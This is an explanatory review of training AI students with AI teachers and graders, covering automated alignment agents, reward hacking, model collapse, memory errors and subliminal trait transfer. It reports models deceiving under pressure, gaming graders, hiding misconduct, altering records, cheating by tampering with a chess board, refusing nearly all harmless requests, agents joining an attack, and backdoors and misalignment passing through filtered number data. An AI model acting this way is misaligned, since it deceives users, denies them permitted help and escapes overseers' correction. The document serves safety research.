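| Deception | Says under pressure what it otherwise treats as false | Gemma-2-2B |
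| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success against the user's wishes | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

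Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results. They could choose the training method and build their own data, but each attempt got only about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. They couldn't use test data, train the student on their own answers or have a larger model write the examples. To enforce these rules, a second copy of Opus 4.8 read each program before it ran.

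Most methods therefore used the student's own answers. For deception, the winning method first recorded the student's answer to a neutral question. It then added pressure or a false statement to the prompt and trained the student to give the same answer. Some examples came in pairs that differed only in whether the statement in the prompt was true, so the student couldn't succeed by contradicting everything.

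Each failure had three to five tests. As in Macina and colleagues' tutoring experiment, the student's score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of the test scores, so a student that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would get zero, where an ordinary average would give 40%. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly lowered the student's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

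According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. But for all ten failures, students followed instructions less well after training, with drops of 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These drops passed the check because, with only 200 test prompts, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

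For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours on each of 30 ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

Neither Anthropic nor Chen and colleagues treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which makes it look better than it would on a fresh test. Anthropic's most striking figures are for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas averaged 20%. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human idea at only 20%, and that idea also trained the student to stick to its own honest answers.

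In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. It tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 optimized for the same kind of audit that produced these scores, so the comparison may favour its solution.

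### Pleasing the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A student model being taught good conduct could likewise learn to do whatever earns a high grade during training.

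Chen and colleagues produced clear examples of this by giving their agents only one test to improve on. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but 2.0% on one unseen test and −11.9% on another, where the student got worse. Three teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different test, also made almost no average difference on tests they hadn't used. Some of their methods raised the jailbreak score by making the student refuse nearly everything, which a separate check for excessive refusal detected. In the worst case, the student complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

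Training on several tests at once gave much better results. The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved the student on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods usually helped in audits with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the student while another scores the student's behaviour. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are good evidence that the students learned more than the format of their tests.

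The unseen tests don't show how far the lesson extends, because each covered the same underlying failure in a new setting. A student that has learned not to lie under pressure might still lie when instructed to. Higher scores in training also stopped predicting better conduct. On Petri's deception scale, where 10 is worst, the untrained student scored 7.5, a student trained with a middling method scored 5.4 and one trained with the winning method scored 5.7. The scores for prompt injection followed a similar pattern, at 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so they can't tell whether the benefit really levels off.

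Testing in new situations continues to reveal new problems. After Claude improved on the blackmail tests, Anthropic tried other simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

Good results on unseen tests can't fully show that a student has learned the intended conduct, because a capable student might work out what each new grader prefers. OpenAI found that its o3 and newer models reasoned more about how they were being graded or overseen as reinforcement learning on skills continued. Højmark and colleagues' method tests for this more directly by giving models opposite beliefs about what the grader prefers. If a model's conduct changes with the belief, it is at least partly following the grader.

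Grading the student's reasoning as well as its actions may not solve the problem, because the student can learn to write reasoning that looks good. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* warns that training against hidden misconduct may teach a model to hide it better. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses a case in which OpenAI accidentally let its AI graders score models' reasoning. OpenAI presented evidence that the reasoning was still useful for monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

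### When teacher and grader share a blind spot

An AI grader can't correct a mistake that it doesn't recognize. Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 examples, 100 of them flawed, and the grader accepts all the good ones. If it catches 90 of the flawed examples, about 1% of the remaining set is flawed. If it tends to miss the same flaws as the teacher and catches only 20, the figure is about 8%. Asking the same grader again won't help much, and reinforcement learning can make the problem worse by rewarding the student for the flaw.

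When Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's preference model to select the examples of good behaviour, the student did even worse than the one that took the unethical option 15% of the time. They think the preference model, like Claude, was a poor judge of proper conduct in those scenarios. Giving Claude better instructions for writing the examples did work.

Chen and colleagues' study faces the same risk, because Claude models designed the training, checked it for cheating, and both ran and judged the Petri audits. The monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most of which involved resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Some of the tests also used fixed rules instead of an AI judge, which gives a partly independent check. But if Claude models share a mistaken idea of, say, when a polite evasion counts as deception, the student model could learn it and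 still pass the audit.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of failure can happen without any AI system sabotaging the work. Much alignment research involves judgments that are hard to check, so both people and AI agents may miss the same systematic error and wrongly conclude that the next model is safe. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens. Its argument applies less to Chen and colleagues' ten failures, which have established tests, than to failures that nobody has yet written a test for.

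## How mistakes are inherited and compounded

An error that gets past the grader reaches the student, and sometimes the student's own students. In the simplest case, the student copies a wrong answer. When developers train each new model on the previous one's outputs, rare cases can also disappear, even if no single output is wrong. An agent whose weights never change can still keep repeating a mistake stored in its memory. These problems need different remedies. Correcting wrong answers, for example, doesn't restore rare cases that have dropped out of the training data.

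### Copying a wrong answer

Fine-tuning makes the student more likely to give the teacher's answers, right or wrong, but the student doesn't necessarily end up with the teacher's error rate. Suppose that on one kind of problem the teacher gives the right answer 70% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time. A student that learns these proportions exactly, but always writes its most probable answer, will be right every time.

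A student model can avoid copying its teacher's mistakes when nothing in the problems predicts where the teacher will make them. If the teacher instead gets every problem with a negative number wrong, the student sees only wrong answers to those problems and learns them as confidently as it learns right answers to other problems.

In experiments by Burns and colleagues, student models usually beat their weak teachers, but often got worse with more training as they learned the teachers' mistakes. Small students are also prone to hallucination after distillation and often fail on rarely mentioned facts, according to the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

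### How a student can surpass a flawed teacher

Developers can also improve the teacher's answers before the student trains on them. In majority voting, the teacher answers each problem several times and the student trains on the most common answer. Alternatively, developers can keep only the answers that pass a verifier.

In an invented example, two teachers answer a set of 1,000 problems, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Both teachers are right 70% of the time. The first makes independent errors, with a 70% chance of being right on every attempt at every problem. The second makes fixed errors, so it is always right on 700 problems and always wrong on the other 300. A verifier accepts every right answer and one in ten wrong answers.

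| | Independent errors | Fixed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with one attempt per problem | 70% | 70% |
| Correct answers after a vote over 5 attempts | 83.7% | 70% |
| Correct answers after a vote over 25 attempts | 98.3% | 70% |
| Correct answers among those the verifier accepts | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| Problems with at least one correct answer in 5 attempts | 99.8% | 70% |

The figure of 83.7% is the chance that at least three of five independent attempts are right:

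$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2+5(0.7)^4(0.3)+(0.7)^5=0.837$$

Most teachers probably fall between these extremes. If a teacher has an 80% chance of answering correctly on each of 800 problems and a 30% chance on each of the other 200, its average is still 70%. Taking the majority of five votes raises that to 78.6%, but a very large number of votes leaves it at about 80%, because voting makes the answers to the 200 harder problems reliably wrong. Training on the majority answers then reinforces those mistakes, as it can in R-Zero. Combining votes from several teachers helps only if they get different problems wrong, and teachers that share a base model may not.

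The verifier handles both kinds of error because it checks each answer instead of comparing it with the teacher's other answers. But because it can only reject answers, the student gets no correct examples for the 300 problems that one teacher always gets wrong, and needs practice or another teacher to learn them. Filtering also makes hard problems rarer in the training data.

### Losing rare cases over generations

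Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when each generation of a model learns from the previous generation's outputs. They found that the models gradually degenerate, which they call model collapse. Early on, the models lose the rare cases in the original data (its tails). Later, their outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less.

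They name three sources of error. A limited sample may leave out rare cases by chance, the model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best fit. Sampling alone is enough to cause collapse, as a model with only two numbers to learn shows. The model is a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Each generation draws $n$ samples $x_i$ from the current curve and fits a new curve by maximum likelihood, which chooses the mean and variance that make those samples most probable:

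$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i,\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\hat\mu)^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2$$

The fitted variance is slightly too small on average because it is measured from the mean of the samples, which lie closer to that mean than to the true one. With 100 samples, each generation keeps 99% of the variance on average, so about 37% ($0.99^{100}$) is left after 100 generations. If the mean hasn't moved, a curve that narrow produces values more than three original standard deviations from the centre about once in 1.4 million draws, compared with once in 370 at the start.

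A few runs with unusually high variance raise that average, and the median run has only about 13% of its variance left. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, and Shumailov and colleagues proved their theorem for that version. The variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1, so the bias isn't the underlying cause. Chance losses accumulate because each generation learns only from the samples it received, and nothing restores what earlier generations lost.

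The same thing happens to words. If the next set of training text happens not to include a rare word, a model that only counts words will never produce it again. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long this takes for such a model. A word that occurred $\lambda$ times in the original text is still in use after $k$ generations with probability

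$$\Pr(\text{survives})\ge 1-e^{-\lambda/k}$$

A word that occurred 1,000 times will almost certainly survive 100 generations. A word that occurred 100 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving, and a word that occurred once has only about a 1% to 3% chance. Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting is slow for reasonably common words, at least in models this simple.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, OPT-125M, which they fine-tuned on a standard text collection. Each later generation trained on the previous one's continuations of the original passages. The models got worse at predicting real text, but only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. Without that data, later generations lost variety, producing more of the text that the first model was likely to write. They also introduced new errors, producing some text that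 the first model would never have written. By the fifth generation, a model continued a passage about medieval church building with text about something "translated into more than 100" languages.

### Keeping the original data

In the Gaussian example, each new dataset replaces the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers normally add new data to what they already have. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. Error on stories like the originals rose with every generation when each model learned only from its predecessor's stories, but stayed level or fell when each model learned from the originals and all the stories generated since.

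The size of the accumulated collection explained only part of its benefit. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the data but made each synthetic set as large as the accumulated one, the models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed original collection, even one written by AI.

A simpler model, linear regression, shows why accumulation helps. Let $d$ be the number of input variables, $T$ the number of examples added per generation and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in each example. The expected error of the $n$-th model is

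$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n,\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\le\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

Every generation adds the full effect of its noise when new data replaces the old. If the data accumulates instead, the $i$-th batch makes up $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, so it adds only $1/i^2$ to the squared error, and these additions never total more than $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. The table compares three ways of training the 100th model, with the first model's error set to 1. The last row applies the same calculation to real data.

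| Training data for the 100th model | Error |
|---|---|
| Only the 99th model's outputs | 100 |
| The original data and all 99 sets of outputs | 1.63 |
| 100 sets of real data | 0.01 |

Accumulation prevents the runaway error, but in this calculation the 99 synthetic sets leave the model worse than the original data alone would have, and far worse than an equal amount of new real data would have. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image experiment, the error of models generating human faces also rose slowly when they trained on accumulated data. The models kept generating faces of both sexes but apparently stopped generating glasses and other accessories.

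Later work disputes, in part, which of these results count as collapse. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. An error of 1.63 is a collapse if any increase counts, but not if the error has to grow without limit. It is also a collapse under the definition in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), which compares the model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. Whether Shumailov and colleagues' language models collapsed also depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that those models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly they predict real text, levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

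Papers also disagree substantively about mixing real and synthetic data. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) holds the total amount of training data fixed and finds that synthetic data generally continues to do damage unless its share shrinks towards zero. It also finds that the damage is generally worse in larger models when the synthetic data differs significantly from the real data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds that collapse is inevitable if synthetic data completely replaces real data, but that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. Both findings can be true, since a small share of real data may stop errors from growing indefinitely without removing the damage done by the synthetic data.

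*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases that break those assumptions, where models collapse arbitrarily fast even though data accumulates.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic decline in models trained on web data, because developers keep old data and filter what they add. They do expect models to lose some rare data, though they can't say how much or how quickly. Schaeffer also worked on Gerstgrasser and colleagues' paper, so this isn't an independent assessment of that paper. *Context Collapse* (2026) similarly concludes that carefully accumulating data can avoid catastrophe but that synthetic data still makes it harder for models to improve. Some recent work therefore focuses on rare cases. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse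 in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) forecasts the chance that a model's coverage of a rare group will fall below a chosen level within a set number of generations.

A single round of distillation is one generation, which in the Gaussian example removes 1% of the variance. The risk grows when each student becomes the next teacher and nobody goes back to the original data, or when the teacher writes only its most likely answers. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' models declined faster when they sampled text at a temperature of 0.3 instead of 1.0. Going back to the original data can be hard because often nobody has recorded which training texts came from a model. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) addresses this situation.

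### Reusing a faulty memory

Errors can build up without any training if an agent saves its attempts and later uses them as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that work this way, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans a car's path and one identifies attacks on a network. For each new task, the agent retrieves one to four similar stored tasks, along with what it did for each.

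The more closely a stored task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's new output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. It helps when the stored attempt was good, but a bad attempt leads to another, which the agent may then store as well.

The experiments compared several rules for what goes into memory. The fixed memory held 100 or 180 initial examples and never grew. The strict rule, a stand-in for a careful human reviewer, added only attempts that matched the known correct result. The table gives success rates in percent.

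| Rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add what an AI judge approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Add only correct attempts | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| AI judge, then delete unhelpful records | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Only correct attempts, then delete unhelpful records | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

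Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, although the difference was negligible for network attacks. Xiong and colleagues tested whether errors in memory were responsible by letting the driving agent retrieve the same examples with correct paths in place of its stored ones. The agent immediately did better. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent stored everything or relied on the AI judge, and it closed when the agent stored only correct attempts.

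A memory with many errors can still be useful. With the AI judge, the health-records agent answered about 750 of its 2,392 questions correctly but added almost 1,800 records, so at least 1,000 of those records must have been wrong. The agent still did nearly twice as well as with the fixed memory. The judge may have rejected the worst attempts and kept many that were wrong only in a detail.

Deletion depends even more on the quality of the judge. The rule in the last two rows waits until the agent has retrieved a record a minimum number of times and then deletes it if

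$$\frac{1}{f}\sum_{m=1}^{f}\Phi(q_m,e_m)\le\beta$$

Here $f$ is the number of times the agent has retrieved the record, $\Phi$ scores the agent's attempt $e_m$ at task $q_m$ using the record, and $\beta$ is a threshold. The rule can delete a correct record if it leads to poor results on other tasks. The rule improved all three agents when the scores were correct, but with the AI judge's scores it lowered the network agent's success rate by 7.6 points, apparently because the judge sometimes discarded good examples.

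A simpler rule deletes records that the agent has rarely retrieved recently. When the memory held only correct attempts, this rule removed at least 60% of the records and lowered success by at most 1.5 points. The health-records agent scored 42.9% using both deletion rules, which left only 248 records in its memory.

The strict rule used the correct result for every task, which an agent at work usually doesn't have. A verifier could replace the known result for some tasks. For the rest, the AI judge's rows are the more realistic guide.

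### Spread between agents

When several agents share a memory, one agent can record a mistake that others then follow. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memories, warns that corrupt information can spread this way faster than safety checks on individual agents can contain it, because each agent treats the shared store as reliable. Information that was correct when recorded can also cause mistakes once it is out of date. If one agent records a stock level and another later restocks the item, a third agent that reads the old record may order too much.

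*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a memory service that tracks who may read a record, which version is current and where the record came from. When a new fact contradicts an old one, the service marks the old one as inactive. The source information also helps developers remove errors, because deleting a mistake leaves behind any records that agents later based on it, and developers can find those only by tracing each record to its source.

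Agents can also pass errors directly in messages. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) models how an initial discrepancy changes as it passes from agent to agent. If each of five agents in a row enlarges the discrepancy by 20%, it grows to about 2.5 times its original size. If each reduces it by 20%, it shrinks to about a third. Adding agents can therefore correct an error or magnify it, depending on what each does with its input.

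It is harder to tell whether a particular message caused a particular mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages and files in July, and roughly 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face. This does not by itself show that one agent taught another. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses records of agents answering questions together to estimate how one agent's messages affect another's errors. Its method learns separate effects for messages from senders that were right and senders that were wrong, then weights the two by how likely the sender was to be wrong. Across three arrangements of agents and three sets of questions, this generally predicted the receivers' errors better than looking at each receiver alone. The messages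 helped to predict errors even when the sender had been right, so checking only for senders' wrong answers would miss some of the risk.

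## How a teacher's traits pass through data that does not mention them

A student can acquire a teacher's preferences, or worse traits, from training data in which nobody can find a trace of them, whereas an error it copies from the teacher is visible in the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. Other researchers have since reproduced it many times, but they disagree about what causes it and how far it extends outside the laboratory.

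### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues made a teacher and a student from the same model. They gave the teacher a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's messages) telling it to love owls, then had it write sequences of numbers such as 285, 574, 384. A program discarded any reply that wasn't just numbers in a strict format. The researchers fine-tuned the student on the remaining sequences, without the system prompt, and asked it about its favourite animal in many ways.

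According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), GPT-4.1 students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A student whose teacher had no favourite named that same animal or tree 12% of the time. That student also trained on number sequences, so the training format can't explain the difference.

The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. In another experiment, the teacher had been trained on insecure code and had become broadly misaligned, meaning prone to harmful answers. The researchers kept only its correct mathematical solutions and removed any whose reasoning looked misaligned. A student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. Number sequences from a misaligned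 teacher had the same effect, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed hints of the trait. They had language models classify the data and showed examples of it to a model in its prompt. Neither method reliably detected the trait, and the researchers found no sign of it when they read many examples themselves.

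Changing the student gave better evidence that the numbers contained no generally understandable reference to owls. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student, though both should have picked up such a reference. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model.

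*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Its main findings are the same, but while the 2025 summary required teacher and student to share a base model, the *Nature* abstract also allows base models that are "behaviourally matched". The paper also recommends that safety evaluations check where a model and its training data came from, as well as how the model behaves. The researchers acknowledge that favourite animals are simple traits and that the mechanism needs more study.

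### Why a shared starting point matters

Hinton and colleagues trained a student that learned to recognize handwritten 3s without seeing any. Cloud and colleagues went further, using a small digit classifier with three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits through its ten ordinary outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It learned to classify digits without seeing any digits or labels.

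They also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. The argument is short for squared error. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$ for the input $x$. Teacher and student both start with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher's own training then moves it a small distance $\Delta$. The student learns to match the teacher's outputs by minimizing

$$L(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\bigl\|f_\theta(x)-f_{\theta_0+\Delta}(x)\bigr\|^2$$

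The inputs $x$ can be anything, including noise. Let $J_x$ be the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with each weight, measured at $\theta_0$. Because $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J_x\Delta$. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ therefore moves the student by

$$s=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[J_x^{\top}J_x\,\Delta\bigr]$$

The dot product of the two movements tells us whether the student goes in the teacher's direction:

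$$\Delta\cdot s=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\|J_x\Delta\|^2\ \ge\ 0$$

A squared length is never negative, so the student can't move the opposite way. The student stays still only if training left the teacher's outputs on these inputs unchanged.

Now suppose the teacher got its trait from one small gradient step on a loss $L_{\text{trait}}$, so that $\Delta=-\varepsilon\nabla L_{\text{trait}}(\theta_0)$. The student's step changes the same loss by about

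$$\nabla L_{\text{trait}}(\theta_0)\cdot s=-\frac{\Delta\cdot s}{\varepsilon}\ \le\ 0$$

The student gets better at whatever the teacher was learning, even if the inputs have nothing to do with it.

A model with only two weights, $(a,b)$, illustrates this. The teacher and student both start at $(0,0)$, and training has moved the teacher to $(1,0)$. The trait is the value of $a$, but the student is trained only to match a different output, the sum $a+b$. The teacher's sum is 1 and the student's is 0, so the loss is $\tfrac12(a+b-1)^2$ and its gradient at the start is $(-1,-1)$. One step of size 0.1 moves the student to $(0.1,0.1)$, which raises its trait from 0 to 0.1.

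If training continues, the student stops at $(0.5,0.5)$ because its sum then matches the teacher's exactly. At that point it has only half of the teacher's trait, and it has acquired a value of $b$ that the teacher doesn't have.

A different starting point can reverse the result. A student that starts at $(0,3)$ has a sum of 3, which is too high, so the same training step takes it to $(-0.2,2.8)$ and its trait falls.

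The theorem covers one very small step and doesn't predict how strong the trait will become after thousands of larger ones. It also concerns a teacher whose weights have changed, so it doesn't directly apply to the best-known experiment, where the owl teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its prompt. The theorem shows that a shared starting point is enough under its conditions, but leaves open whether traits can sometimes pass without one.

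*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) gives some evidence that accidental features of the weights affect how strongly traits transfer. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights of teacher and student, and the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

### The steering-vector explanation

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain how a prompt can have a similar effect to changing a model's weights. As a model reads text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to shift the model's behaviour, for example towards talking about cats.

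They measured the average shift that the cat prompt causes in the teacher, and the average shift that fine-tuning causes in the student:

$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[h(\text{trait prompt},x)-h(\text{neutral prompt},x)\bigr]$$

$$v_{\text{student}}=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral prompt},x)-h(\text{neutral prompt},x)\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is a request for numbers, and $h$ and $h_{\text{student}}$ give the activations of the original model and the fine-tuned student. During training, the direction of the student's shift grew closer to that of the teacher's. For a student trained on ordinary numbers, the cosine similarity between the two shifts stayed at about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction.

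Two things can point the same way without one causing the other, so Blank and colleagues added and removed the vectors.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the teacher's prompt but remove $v_{\text{teacher}}$ while it writes the numbers | Its student acquires almost none of the trait |
| Give the teacher no trait prompt but add $v_{\text{teacher}}$ | Its student acquires the trait |
| Add $v_{\text{student}}$ to an untrained model | The model shows the trait |
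| Undo the student's shift along $v_{\text{student}}$ | Over half of the trait disappears |

This also suggests how numbers that don't mention cats can pass on a preference for them. Adding a cat vector to a model makes it talk about cats, but also slightly changes which digits it writes, in ways that depend on that model's weights. The filter removes the talk about cats and leaves the changes in the digits. The student can reproduce those changes by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. In another model, the cat vector affects digits differently. Consistent with this, steering an OLMo model with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under the same traits.

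Students learned even random vectors from data generated by teachers steered with them. Nobody would notice this from the students' answers, because a random vector doesn't correspond to any recognizable trait.

The explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals and found that students usually acquired the traits whose vectors strongly steered their teacher. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and students didn't learn those preferences. But Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, later got strong preferences for rabbits and frogs in the same model by changing the training settings. A trait with a weak steering vector can therefore still transfer.

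The vector doesn't account for everything in Blank and colleagues' own experiments either, and they claim only that it is the main route. Adding it to Qwen produced a weaker preference for cats than fine-tuning did, and their results were less clear when they trained Qwen for longer.

The feature of the numbers that carries the trait may also differ between models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's sequences. They then built new sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. These random sequences kept 40% to 92% of the original transfer in small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Order seems to matter more in GPT-4.1 nano, where shuffling the teacher's numbers across all its replies had sharply reduced the effect.

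### More than a favourite animal

A system prompt or a steering vector can easily give a model a favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested traits that are harder to produce that way.

One experiment used a small neural network with random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others. No language model could have seen this function in pretraining, and a 35B Qwen teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The student trained only on the teacher's continuations of word lists and its answers to ordinary instructions, with all digits and task-related words removed. Before this training, the student almost never gave an answer in the right format. Afterwards, its answers explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula.

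The student learned something useful about the function only when it was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. A student trained on the same teacher's text learned only the answer format. Text alone was enough for counting letters in a string of words, where training on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised the student's accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

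In both cases Dubiński and colleagues also searched for the best single steering vector. On letter counting it reached only 48.8%. On the random network it did as well as the student for inputs within the training range, but outside that range it accounted for only 11% of the variation, compared with the student's 29%. So at least some of what passes to a student is more complicated than one vector.

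Number sequences also transferred a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The teacher answered in French if the question contained a female name. A student trained on its number sequences answered in French 23.5% of the time when the question contained a female name and never when it contained a male one. In another experiment, the teacher cheated against a chess program that it could beat only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students of ordinary or randomly steered teachers.

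A trait learned from text can show up in pictures. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on number sequences from a teacher that favoured an animal. When one of these students processed the text prompts for an image generator, the generator drew that animal more often than it did with the original model.

### Is low-rank fine-tuning responsible?

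Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is a fragile by-product of low-rank fine-tuning. They trained students on 10,000 number sequences at many ranks. The preference was strongest at intermediate ranks and weak at very low and high ranks. It peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning in three models.

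Nief and colleagues found that the system prompt also matters. Qwen's default prompt begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". They trained students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher using this prompt, a version naming ChatGPT and OpenAI, or an empty prompt. Then they tested each student with all three. These are the percentages of answers mentioning wolves at rank 32.

| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt | Tested with empty prompt |
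|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 19.9 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 95.7 | 13.0 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 18.8 | 16.0 |

In each column, the two students trained with a prompt other than the test prompt score almost the same. Their score is probably just how often the model mentions wolves under that test prompt. Only the student trained with the test prompt scores higher, by a very large margin for the ChatGPT prompt and a small one for the empty prompt.

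They then switched the low-rank correction on and off at different words as the model read its prompt. Switching it on only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the preference, while switching it on everywhere else restored very little. The student had apparently tied the trait to a word present in both training and testing. When the system prompt was empty, the formatting markers around each message served the same purpose.

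This is good evidence that the trait depends on context. But developers often use the same message format, and sometimes the same system prompt, in training and in the finished product, so a safety test that uses a different prompt could miss a trait that users would see every day.

The claim about rank has not held up as well. Nief and colleagues compared all ranks at one learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, but Feng and colleagues point out that low ranks need larger steps. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the inverted U disappeared, and transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. They also varied the amount of data and added penalties that keep the trained changes small.

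| Teacher's animal | Number sequences | Student's training | Answers naming the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 25,800 | Rank 1 | 87% |
| Cat | 25,800 | All weights | 3% |
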